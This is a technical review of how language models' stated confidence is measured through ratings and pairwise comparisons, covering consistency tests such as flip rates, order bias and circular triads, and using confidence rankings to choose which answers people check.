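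In Elo scoring, the winner of each comparison gains exactly as many points as the loser loses, so the average score stays at 1,000. If the scores spread about equally in both directions, the scaled average is close to 0.5 however accurate the model is. A model with 30% accuracy would then seem overconfident by 20 points, and one with 90% accuracy would seem underconfident by 40, even if both chose at random. In the study, stronger models look underconfident in their relative scores but not in their ordinary ratings, which the scaling would produce anyway. The study's other evidence for the effect comes from ordinary ratings and doesn't have this flaw.

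The scores also depend on the other questions in the pool. An answer that scores 0.9 on an easy test may have a very different chance of being right than one that scores 0.9 on GPQA.

### The hidden-answer test

To see whether the comparisons depend on the answers or only on how hard the questions look, Shrivastava and colleagues had GPT-4o repeat the comparisons without seeing the answers. The area fell from 87.2% to 81.9%, only 2.1 points below the area for the direct ratings, which the model gave along with its answers.

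A random order would get a score equal to GPT-4o's accuracy, so the share of the benefit that remained depends on that accuracy. If the model was right 77% of the time, for example, comparisons without answers would have kept about half of the improvement over a random order.

However, the test changed the wording of the prompt as well as the visibility of the answers. The new prompt was "Which question is more difficult?" and did not mention the model's confidence or its chance of being right. *Question Difficulty Ranking for Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension* (2024) had already put this question to models to rank exam questions. A question can be difficult for most people but easy for the model, so some of the 5.3-point fall may come from the wording. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by having models sort four questions by how hard they expect to find them.

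A similar test of direct ratings had mixed results. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked six small models to rate their confidence with and without seeing their own answer, and used the ratings to predict whether the answer was right. On TriviaQA, seeing the answer raised the accuracy of these predictions from 70% to 79% for Llama 3 8B and from 64% to 73% for Qwen2.5 7B. For the two Llama 2 models and Gemma 2 9B, it changed accuracy by about one point at most, and sometimes lowered it. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* proposes leaving the answer out to improve calibration, though good calibration doesn't require good discrimination.

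When a model judges whether it can answer a question without first answering it, its judgment may not be specific to that model. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. After Moran and Whiting adjusted for differences in overall accuracy, a model that said it could answer a question was hardly more likely to do better on it than a model that said it couldn't. Mathematics seemed to be an exception only because reasoning models worked out the problem before saying whether they could solve it.

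These results apply to judgments the model made without seeing its answers, so they don't show that GPT-4o's comparisons depended mostly on difficulty when it could see them. A more direct test would keep the questions and the prompt the same but replace a right answer with a plausible wrong one. If the model's choices stayed the same, they would depend on the questions alone.

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* did this with ratings, and the ratings barely changed. On TriviaQA, the models were even slightly more confident in another model's wrong answer than in the right answer in its less common form. There seems to be no such test of comparisons between questions.

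Self-consistency also partly reflects how difficult a problem is. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, measured the difficulty of mathematics problems by the share of other models that got them wrong. They looked only at problems that a model had solved, so the results could not simply reflect confidence predicting the model's own errors. Disagreement among the model's sampled answers had an average rank correlation of 0.44 with difficulty, compared with 0.14 for the average uncertainty of its tokens.

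Confidence rankings that follow question difficulty are often good enough for selective answering, since models make more mistakes on hard questions. They fail when a question looks easy but is likely to mislead the model. TruthfulQA consists of such questions, and self-consistency did better than comparisons on it for four of the five models that Shrivastava and colleagues tested.

### Later tests and open-ended answers

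No full replication on 2026 models appears to exist. The closest study is *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025), which tested GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. Its tests included multiple-choice questions and open-ended questions from TriviaQA and GSM8K.

The model saw two questions, chose the one it was more confident of answering correctly, and then answered both. Steyvers and colleagues took the pairs where it answered exactly one question correctly and counted how often it had chosen that question. This is the same quantity as AUROC, so the table compares it with the AUROC of ordinary ratings. All the figures are from before any extra training.

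| Test | GPT-4.1-mini, ratings | GPT-4.1-mini, comparisons | Llama 3.1 70B, ratings | Llama 3.1 70B, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

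Comparisons did better in six of the 12 cases and worse in the other six. On the open-ended questions, they helped GPT-4.1-mini, especially in mathematics, but not Llama. They had no consistent advantage even though the pairs left out questions with equal agreement among sampled answers, which should have made the comparisons easier.

This result is compatible with the earlier one because the procedures differ in two ways. First, Steyvers and colleagues counted single choices, whereas Shrivastava and colleagues combined about 30 per question, which averages out much of the noise and may explain most of the advantage over a single rating. Second, the models in the later study chose before they answered but gave their ratings afterwards, so the comparisons were another hidden-answer test. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.47 on TruthfulQA, about the same as guessing, as we would expect if it chose according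 to how difficult the questions seemed.

Steyvers and colleagues then trained the models to give better ratings, using agreement among sampled answers as a guide. The AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini's ratings on GSM8K rose from 0.53 to 0.77, but the score for its comparisons on the same test fell from 0.75 to 0.68. Training on comparisons didn't reliably improve ratings either. The researchers conclude that models learn rating and comparing as separate routines. Training on one response format may not carry over to another, so this is weak evidence that an untrained model uses different signals for the two tasks. But a developer who improves a model's confidence ratings can't assume that its comparisons will also improve.

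## Testing whether a model's comparisons are consistent

The Bradley–Terry model can turn almost any set of choices into scores, even random ones. A ranking of answers by confidence therefore doesn't prove that the language model has a stable order of confidence. Researchers can test for one without knowing which answers are right by repeating pairs, swapping the order of the two items, counting circular triads, and using half of the comparisons to predict the other half.

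### Repeating the same pair

Researchers can retest a pair just as they retest ratings. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, summarizes the results with the flip rate:

flip rate = 1 − (number of trials with the most common verdict / number of trials)

If a model picks A in 43 of 50 trials, the flip rate is 0.14. Two independent trials would disagree with each other more often, about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

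A high flip rate is sometimes expected. The Bradley–Terry model predicts an even split between two items with equal scores, but a 98% win rate for an item that is 4 points ahead. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) therefore treats flips between distant items as strong evidence of error and flips between close items as normal. An average flip rate counts both equally, so it may be a poor measure of how accurate the ranking is.

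Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. At a temperature of 1, the average flip rates were 13.3% and 13.9%, but the medians were 4% and 6%. Most of the flipping came from a minority of questions, with eight questions per model having flip rates above 20%. At a temperature of zero, the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. The order of the two answers varied randomly between trials, so these flip rates include both run-to-run variation and the effect of order.

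### Swapping the order

A model that always picks the first item passes the repeat test perfectly. If the program also lists the items in a fixed order, item 1 beats all the others, item 2 beats all but item 1, and so on. The choices form a perfect ranking without circular triads, and each half of them predicts the other, but the ranking is just the numbering of the items. Swapping the items reveals the problem, because the winner then changes in every pair. The test is a simple count:

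order disagreement = pairs whose winner changes after the swap / all pairs

*Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison* (Li, 2025) applied this test to six models that are now old. One of them, GPT-4.1 mini, compared the quality of 100 short poems, judging each pair in both orders. The winner changed with the order in 39% of pairs. Three runs of the experiment gave almost identical results, so repeating the pairs in only one order would have made the model look very consistent and hidden the effect of position.

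Li also estimated how often the models' choices were wrong, without an answer key. If every choice has the same probability ε of being wrong, the two orders disagree with probability

2ε(1 − ε)

For the poems, Li's best estimate of ε was 13%, which implies a disagreement of 23%, but the observed disagreement was 39%. The assumption of equal errors therefore fits poorly, probably because the model made most of its errors on poems of similar quality. Such errors hardly change the poems' total wins, which Li used to estimate ε. Each of three changes to the prompt's wording also shifted the estimates by more than a third on average.

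Researchers can add order bias to the Bradley–Terry model as an extra term, b:

P(A over B, A first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(x_A − x_B + b))

P(A over B, A second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(x_A − x_B − b))

A positive b favors the first item. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. The log-odds are 2.20 and −0.41. Half their sum, 0.90, is the distance between A and B, and half their difference, 1.30, is b. Without the bias, A would win 71% of the time. With it, the first of two equally good items would win 79% of the time. Estimating b requires comparisons in which the order varies independently of the items. If A always comes first, there is no way to separate its score from the advantage of its position.

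In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a simpler correction. They average A's probability of winning over the two orders, which gives 65% in the example.

A single bias term can miss order effects that differ between pairs. If a model favors the first item in some pairs and the second in others, b can be close to zero even though order decides many of its choices. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, found a similar pattern in multiple-choice questions. They rotated the answer options and counted how many questions got a different answer in at least one rotation. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering MMLU questions made its accuracy depend much less on the position of the right answer. The standard deviation of accuracy across positions fell from 5.6 to 0.8 percentage points, but the share of questions whose answer changed fell only from 55% to 53%.

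### Counting circular triads

Repeating and swapping test one pair at a time. Circular triads show whether choices about different pairs fit together. Suppose a model compares five answers and makes these choices:

| Answer | Beats | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 3 |
| B | C, D, E | 3 |
| C | D, E | 2 |
| D | E | 1 |
| E | A | 1 |

Five answers form ten groups of three. In a group that isn't circular, exactly one answer beats the other two. An answer with s wins does this in s(s − 1)/2 groups, so subtracting these from the total leaves the circular triads:

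T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2

Here T = 10 − (3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 3. The largest possible number is

T_max = (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd, or (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even

which is 5 for five answers. Kendall and Babington Smith proposed the coefficient of consistency in 1940:

ζ = 1 − T/T_max

The example gives ζ = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. A value of 1 means there are no circular triads, and 0 means there are as many as possible.

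All three circular triads come from one choice, E over A. If the model had chosen A, the wins would have been 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the coefficient would have been 1. If the only unexpected choice had been B over A, there would have been no circular triads, because the choices would still fit a ranking with B first. The coefficient therefore drops sharply when the model reverses two distant items, but can stay the same when it reverses neighbors.

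Five answers are also too few for a useful test. If a judge decides each comparison by flipping a coin, any group of three answers has a one-quarter chance of being circular. With five answers, this gives 2.5 circular triads and a coefficient of 0.5 on average, so the model in the example did slightly worse than this average. Coin flips also give a perfect coefficient of 1 about 12% of the time. With 30 answers, the average coefficient from coin flips falls to about 0.09.

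Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, show how to estimate the coefficient when the model has compared only some of the pairs. The researcher finds the groups of three in which the model compared all three pairs, and calculates the share that are circular. If r is that share, the estimate is

ζ ≈ 1 − r · [n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6] / T_max

This works if the researcher chose the pairs at random. For large n, the formula is close to 1 − 4r.

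Pokharel and colleagues asked three small models which of two families seeking homeless services was more vulnerable, and which of two emergency patients should be seen first. Each model compared about 40% of the pairs, in two separate runs. The table also shows how well the two runs' rankings agree, measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Model | ζ, families | τ, families | ζ, patients | τ, patients |
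|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

For the families, Qwen had the most circular triads but the most stable ranking. Contradictory choices can still produce the same ranking every time, for example if the same contradictions recur or if they average out over many comparisons. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure both properties, and the results for the families support this. For the patients, self-agreement was almost equal across the three models, so the order of their τ values means little.

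They also claim that the models' errors don't follow the Bradley–Terry pattern, in which items further apart are easier to compare. Their evidence is that the share of circular triads stayed about the same in random subsets of different sizes. But a random subset has the same expected share as the full set whatever pattern the errors follow, so this result isn't evidence against Bradley–Terry.

### Predicting one half from the other

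In a split-half test, a researcher randomly divides the pairs into two halves, fits scores to each half and correlates the two sets of scores. Scores fitted to half the data are less reliable than scores fitted to all of it, so the researcher uses the Spearman–Brown formula with k = 2 to estimate the reliability of scores based on all the comparisons. A correlation of 0.80 between the halves gives a reliability of 0.89.

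The scores from one half of the comparisons can also predict the choices in the other half, with accuracy measured as the share of choices won by the higher-scoring item. Even a perfectly consistent Bradley–Terry judge won't reach 100%, since an item that is one point ahead should win only 73% of the time. The benchmark is therefore the success rate that the scores imply. If they imply 80% and the actual rate is 65%, either the scores are too noisy or a single scale doesn't describe the choices.

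All trials of a pair, in both orders, should go into the same half. Otherwise the test partly measures whether the model repeats its answer to that pair, which it might do for reasons unrelated to a common scale.

### Scale separation reliability

Studies of comparative judgment often report a coefficient that doesn't require splitting the data. Scale separation reliability estimates how much of the variance in the scores reflects real differences between the items:

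SSR = (variance of the scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the scores

If the scores have a variance of 1 and the average squared standard error is 0.2, the reliability is 0.8. The formula requires correct standard errors, which usually require independent comparisons. A model at a temperature of zero may give nearly the same verdict ten times in a row. Counting these as ten independent comparisons shrinks the standard errors and raises the calculated reliability without adding much information.

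Adaptive pairing can also inflate it. To save comparisons, some programs pair items whose current scores are close, because those results are the hardest to predict. An item that wins its first comparisons by luck is then paired with other early winners. If it wins half of these comparisons, its score stays high, whereas winning half against average items would have lowered it.

An extreme case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a judge compares 16 equally good items by flipping a coin. After the first round, the program pairs the eight winners only with each other, and does the same with the eight losers. Only the first round connects the two groups, and the winners won it 8 to 0. With half an imaginary win added to each side, the distance between the groups is ln 17, or 2.83, and its standard error by the usual formula is 1.46. If there are enough later rounds, the scores within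 each group even out. Every item then has a score of either 1.42 or −1.42. The variance is 2.01 and the squared standard error of each score is 0.53, so

SSR = (2.01 − 0.53) / 2.01 = 0.74

If a judge decides each comparison by flipping a coin, the true reliability is zero, but adaptive pairing, which chooses pairs based on earlier results, can inflate the estimate. A second, independent set of comparisons would reveal the inflation, because its scores would be unrelated to those from the first. Choosing the pairs at random avoids the problem. Shrivastava and colleagues did this in their comparisons of confidence, so adaptive pairing can't have inflated their results.

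### Language models comparing facts, preferences and texts

The most thorough of these tests concern facts and preferences. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models compare cities by population, isotopes by half-life, jokes by funniness, and people by which one a self-driving car should sacrifice. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair in both orders under four prompts, several times each.

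For each group of three, with A ranked highest and C lowest, the researchers calculated how far A's win rate over C fell short of what a single scale requires:

max(0, max(P(A over B), P(B over C)) − P(A over C))

In the earlier example with win rates of 80%, 70% and 50%, the shortfall is 0.30. Chawla and colleagues averaged the shortfall over all groups of three and compared it with simulations in which a single scale did explain the choices. For every model and task, the average shortfall was larger than in the simulations, even with the prompt and order held fixed. The excess ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.09 for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemma.

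Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose a model follows the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often. It then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each two thirds of the time, although it never contradicts itself within a ranking. Their model adds up the rankings' predictions, weighted by how often each ranking applies:

P(A over B) = Σ w_k · P_k(A over B)

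where w_k is the weight of ranking k. Each P_k is a Bradley–Terry probability with some chance of a coin flip mixed in. In a form of the split-half test, Chawla and colleagues held out one fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, several rankings predicted the held-out choices at least as well as one ranking did. The gains were largest for isotopes and the car dilemma.

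On the factual tasks, the extra rankings seem to reflect confusion about particular items. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings but 41st in the one with the most weight.

Several rankings can't fully explain the inconsistencies, because the analysis found only one ranking in some models that were clearly inconsistent. On isotopes, Gemma 3 12B had one ranking and an excess of 0.041, while GPT-OSS 20B had about two rankings and an excess of 0.019. Chawla and colleagues also note that errors correlated between comparisons could look like several rankings, and that they have no independent evidence that the rankings exist.

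Qian and colleagues instead allow for differences between judges. Their method, BT-σ, gives each judge k its own noise level:

P_k(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−((x_A − x_B)/σ_k))

The larger a judge's σ_k, the less sharply it distinguishes the items and the closer it is to guessing. σ_k is useful only with several judges, since a single judge's noise can't be told apart from the spacing of the scores. Qian and colleagues tested eight small open models as judges of summaries and chatbot replies. For summaries, a judge's sharpness (1/σ_k) correlated at 0.90 with its freedom from circular triads but only at 0.72 with its agreement with human ratings. For chatbot replies, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.67. These figures are imprecise with only eight judges, but σ_k seems to measure consistency more than accuracy. Qian and colleagues point out that the method can't detect a bias that most judges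 consistently share, such as a preference for longer texts.

Even consistent choices can exaggerate small differences. Yagubyan also had the two models rate each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 10. The average gap between the two answers to a question was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, yet the models often picked the same winner again and again. Yagubyan concludes that forced choice amplifies differences that don't exist.

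This conclusion is slightly too strong. Repeated ratings of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so with 50 ratings per answer, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.1. The measured gaps were larger, so some of the differences were probably real but small. The ratings also averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left little room for the better answer to score higher. The models could also declare a tie, so they weren't strictly forced to choose. The results still show that a model can choose decisively between answers it rates almost the same.

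Comparing items isn't always easier for a model than judging them separately. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) reports that models compared entities on numerical attributes less accurately than they would have by estimating each number separately and comparing the estimates. The smallest models' comparisons were barely better than chance.

### What a test of confidence would have to measure

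These results concern facts, preferences and text quality, so they don't show how consistently a model compares its own confidence in different answers. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) is more relevant because it measures how often models score their own wrong solutions at least as high as their right ones, and separates the error into bias and variance. But ranking solutions by quality is a different task from saying which of two answers the model is more sure of.

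To apply these tests to a language model, a researcher would first have to store the model's answers and show the same ones in every comparison. Otherwise, the model's choice could change because its answer did. Thirty questions make 435 pairs, and testing each pair ten times in each order would take 8,700 calls. That is enough to measure flip rates separately for close and distant pairs, estimate order bias, count circular triads and predict held-out pairs. Some of the work may not need new calls, because Shrivastava and colleagues already compared about 12% of the pairs from 250 questions. Their data should include roughly 4,500 groups of three questions in which every pair was compared.

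The researcher would also need to run the same tests with the prompt "Which question is more difficult?" If the model's choices under the two prompts agreed about as often as its choices in two runs of the confidence prompt, there would be no evidence that the comparisons measure anything beyond difficulty. To find out whether comparing is more reliable than rating, the researcher would need ordinary confidence ratings of the same answers. Split-half tests can then compare the two methods, if both use the same number of calls. Counting circular triads can't, because ratings never produce them.

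## Using stated confidence to decide which answers people check

Ranking answers by confidence is useful mainly because people rarely have time to check them all. Suppose an insurer uses a language model to answer 1,000 customer questions a day and has enough staff to check 100 of the answers. Under a threshold rule, staff check every answer with a confidence below a fixed value, such as 80%. Under a budget rule, they check the 100 answers with the lowest confidence.

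### What each rule depends on

Costs determine where a threshold should be. If a check costs C, an uncaught error costs L, and p is the probability that the answer is right, a check is worthwhile when

(1 − p) · L > C, or p < 1 − C/L

If a check costs $2 and an error costs $40, staff should check every answer with a stated confidence below 95%. This threshold works only if the model is calibrated, so that answers given 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. It also depends on stated confidence staying at the same level when the prompt or scale changes. If the model gives 400 answers a confidence of 96%, and a new wording lowers every number by two points, staff have 400 more answers to check.

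The new wording would not affect a budget rule, because the same 100 answers would still be at the bottom. A budget rule depends only on discrimination and a repeatable order, so paired comparisons can provide all the information required. Its weakness is that the number of checks doesn't rise with the number of errors. Qwen2-VL misidentified the food in 78 of the 100 darkest photographs, so a budget of ten checks would have left at least 68 errors unchecked.

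Two rates describe how well either rule works. Zong and colleagues define the error capture rate as the share of wrong answers that a rule holds back, and correct answer retention as the share of right answers that it lets through. They ranked GPT-5 mini's answers to PopQA questions by verbal confidence and held back the lowest 44%. This captured 66% of the errors and retained 82% of the right answers, whereas a random choice of the same size would have captured 44% and retained 56%.

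Another option is to let the model decide which answers to withhold. With a prompt that announced payoffs and gave principles for honest answering, GPT-5 mini withheld the same share of answers, and those answers included 64% of its errors. This approach did slightly worse than ranking for GPT-5 mini but better for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

### 1,000 answers and 100 checks

Suppose 100 of the insurer's 1,000 answers are wrong. Checking 100 answers at random would find about 10 errors. To estimate how many a confidence ranking would find, assume that confidence in right and wrong answers follows two normal curves of equal width, d′ apart. Staff check every answer below a point t, chosen so that there are 100 checks:

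100 · Φ(t) + 900 · Φ(t − d′) = 100

The first term is the number of wrong answers they check, and the second is the number of right ones. An AUROC of 0.70 corresponds to a d′ of 0.74. The equation then holds when t is about −0.65, which means they check 26 wrong answers.

| Ranking | Errors found | Right answers checked | Errors left | Accuracy after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 90 | 90 | 91.0% |
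| AUROC 0.70 | 26 | 74 | 74 | 92.6% |
| AUROC 0.85 | 46 | 54 | 54 | 94.6% |
| Perfect | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Even with an AUROC of 0.85, more than half of the errors go unchecked. The best of the 33 models in Cacioli's atlas had an AUROC of 0.81 on MMLU, at which people would find about 39 errors.

Saturation greatly reduces the number of errors staff find. Suppose the ranking had an AUROC of 0.85 before saturation, but the model now gives 970 answers the same top value and only the 30 it is least sure of a lower one. About 20 of those 30 are wrong. Staff check all 30 first, then choose the other 70 at random from the tied answers and find about 6 more errors, for a total of 26 instead of the 46 they would find without saturation. If the AUROC before saturation were 0.70, they would find 17 instead of 26. Even if all 30 low-confidence answers were wrong, staff would find only 35 errors.

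A threshold can't solve this, because it selects either at most 30 answers or all 1,000. In this example, two thirds of the 30 low-confidence answers are wrong, so they are well worth checking, but confidence doesn't help staff choose the other 70 answers to check. Cacioli concludes from the small saturated models that a system can't act on a signal that is identical for 97% of inputs, which is slightly too strong.

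### Turning comparison scores into probabilities

An organization that has only comparison scores can use a budget rule immediately. To use a threshold, it must first convert the scores into probabilities by grading a random sample of answers and fitting the logistic curve described earlier, in which α sets the zero point and β converts the unit of the scores. If α is 1 and β is 1.5, answers with Bradley–Terry scores of −1, 0 and 1 have a 38%, 73% and 92% chance of being right, and a threshold of 80% corresponds to a score of about 0.26.

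The sample needs enough errors, not just enough answers. If 10% of answers are wrong, 200 graded answers contain only about 20 errors, which is few for estimating how the chance of error changes with stated confidence. Cacioli gives similar advice for the validity screen, which needs at least 35 errors to establish that a model is confident about everything.

The next day's batch creates another problem, because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. If the insurer sets the average score in each batch to zero, an average answer always gets an estimated 73% chance of being right, even when the questions are much harder.

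Anchor questions put answers from different batches on the same scale. An anchor is a question of known difficulty, for example one that the model got right in six of ten attempts, stored with one of the model's answers to it. The researcher compares the anchors with each other once and fixes their scores. The model then compares each new answer with the anchors to place it on the scale. If an average answer in a harder batch has a score of −1, its estimated chance of being right is 38% instead of 73%.

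*JP-TL-Bench* (2026) uses this design to score translation systems. It compares each new system with 20 fixed anchors and fits each new system's score separately, so adding a system can't change earlier scores. Applying the design to confidence would require anchors that range from easy to hard, so that few new answers win or lose every comparison. Repeating some comparisons between anchors from time to time would also help, since a change in their order or spacing would show that an update to the model had changed the scale.

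Anchors can correct for a change in the mix of questions when the model is less sure of its answers to the new questions, because those answers then lose more comparisons. They can't correct for it when the model is just as sure but wrong more often, as it may be on questions based on common misconceptions. Suppose the share of wrong answers rises from 10% to 30%, while the distribution of scores stays the same among right answers and among wrong answers. If the curve gives an answer a 90% chance of being correct, the true chance is now 70%. A budget rule would still select answers for checking in the best available order, but a threshold rule would leave too many wrong answers unchecked.

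The relationship between confidence and correctness can also weaken, which changes β. In Cacioli's atlas, the average AUROC of stated confidence was 0.75 on applied and professional subjects but 0.66 on formal reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUROC was 0.89 on applied subjects and 0.49 on natural science. Most differences between subjects within a single model are too noisy to rely on, but this one is larger than sampling error would explain. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers on natural science, β should be close to zero, and even a budget rule would do no better than checking at random. These results come from ratings, and it's unknown whether comparisons vary as much between subjects.

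The most direct safeguard is to grade a small random sample from every new batch, including answers with high scores. If staff check only the lowest-ranked answers, they never learn how many of the rest are wrong.

### The cost of comparisons

Unlike confidence ratings, comparisons need separate calls, and the number depends on the design.

| Design | Calls for 1,000 answers | Calls for one more answer |
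|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 499,500 | 1,000 |
| 15 random opponents per answer | 15,000 | 15 |
| 20 anchors | 20,000, plus 190 between anchors | 20 |

Judging each pair in both orders doubles these numbers. Anchors require slightly more judgments than random opponents here, but they let the insurer score an answer without waiting for the rest of the batch.

Comparing each answer with fewer others may be enough. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), which ranks texts by how certain they sound, uses 10 or 25 comparisons per text. It requires at least log N comparisons for each of N texts, or seven each for 1,000 answers, so that the chosen pairs almost certainly connect all the texts. It then adds comparisons between texts with similar ranks. With a budget of 100 checks, the insurer could limit these extra comparisons to answers near rank 100, since the order elsewhere doesn't affect which answers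 staff check.

Whether comparisons are worth the extra calls depends on the alternative. At the average AUROCs that Shrivastava and colleagues measured, the insurer's staff would find about 20 errors with direct ratings (0.65), 30 with self-consistency (0.74) and 32 with comparisons (0.75). Comparisons would take 15,000 more calls than ratings to find about 12 more errors, but self-consistency would find only about 2 fewer errors than comparisons with a similar number of calls.

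### Does the validity screen predict useful confidence?

*Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether the validity screen identifies models whose confidence is useful for selective answering. Twenty models answered 524 questions. After each answer, they chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was right, which gave four levels of confidence. The average AUROC was 0.62 for the 14 models classified as Valid and 0.36 for the three classified as Invalid. DeepSeek-R1 was right 85% of the time overall, but only 11% of the time on the tenth of its answers with the highest confidence.

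Cacioli withdrew this comparison in the November correction, partly because the screen and the AUROC used the same responses. The scoring error mainly affected DeepSeek-R1, which declined to answer 71 of the 72 free-text questions. The software recorded these refusals as wrong answers that the model kept and bet on. On the remaining questions, its accuracy stays near 98% however many answers are kept.

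The verdicts don't predict how well the same models' 0–100 ratings work on MMLU. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking did not get a Valid verdict on the keep-or-withdraw questions, but their ratings had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.77. The ratings of three Gemma 3 models that passed had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.57. Across the 20 models, the rank correlation between how well keep-or-withdraw choices tracked correctness and the AUROC of the ratings was −0.07.

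AUROC itself is a much better predictor when the prompt and the type of question stay the same. The 20 models also rated their confidence on a second sample of MMLU questions, few of which were in the first. Their AUROCs on the two samples correlated at 0.88. An organization can therefore learn more from measuring AUROC on a few hundred of its own questions than from a verdict based on another test.

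### How people read and use stated confidence

The insurer's software chooses which answers to check, but chatbot users have to decide for themselves, often from the wording alone. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers and explanations from three older models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' token confidence had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78, but people's estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

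People did better when the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure" that matched the token confidence. But on multiple-choice questions, where they also had to answer themselves, their answers were no more accurate. They knew too little about the subjects to correct the model, so a warning could help them only if they had a way to check.

Confident wording has a strong effect in other languages too. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time. Multiplying this by how often GPT-4o was confidently wrong gives a nearly 10% risk that someone relies on a confident but wrong answer.

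In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) directly tested whether better discrimination leads to better decisions. They had 110 people judge which of four colors was most common in a cloud of moving dots. An AI assistant then gave its answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and people could change their answers. Li and Steyvers controlled the assistant's accuracy and AUROC.

| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's AUROC | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
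|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

An assistant that was right only 55% of the time but whose stated confidence showed when it was wrong helped people more than a more accurate assistant with an AUROC of 0.89 or less. However, raising the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.76 added only two points, and most language models in Cacioli's atlas don't score far above 0.76. Participants also saw the right answer after each of the 100 rounds, so they could learn how much to trust the assistant's confidence. Chatbot users seldom get such regular feedback.

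People may not agree on what a chatbot's stated confidence means. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. In a survey of 1,000 American users, asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways to verify an answer.

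Warren and colleagues also showed 5,151 people a single chatbot answer, sometimes with a confidence label or percentage. The confidence indicators had a small effect on how people judged the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether a low number would have made people check the answer.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) recorded how people checked a model's answers. The study gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong, along with links and a search tool. People who saw a single score based on the model's stated confidence were no more accurate than people who saw no score (62% against 66%, a difference that could be due to chance). They agreed with the model about as often but were less confident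 in their own answers. People who saw a separate score for each step of the argument searched the web less than those who saw no scores. The researchers didn't select the scores for quality, so the study can't show whether people ignored useful information or had none to use.

The benefit in the insurer's example depends on how skilled the checkers are. In the study, people who saw no score accepted 47% of the wrong answers and rejected 18% of the right ones. If the insurer's staff did no better, checking 100 answers at random would correct about 5 errors and introduce 16. Choosing the answers by stated confidence with an AUROC of 0.70 would correct 14 and introduce 13, for almost no net gain. With an AUROC of 0.85, the checks would correct 24 and introduce 10. Trained staff with access to the policies should do much better than laypeople facing hard medical questions, but less reliable checkers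 depend more on a good ranking.

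## What a consistent self-report does not show

In an example from Wang and Stengel-Eskin, a model reports 90% confidence that a certain person was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 90% confidence that the same person was born in 1990. It could give these same answers every day for a year and be perfectly reliable. But the two dates can't both be right, so at least one of them has a chance of 50% or less.

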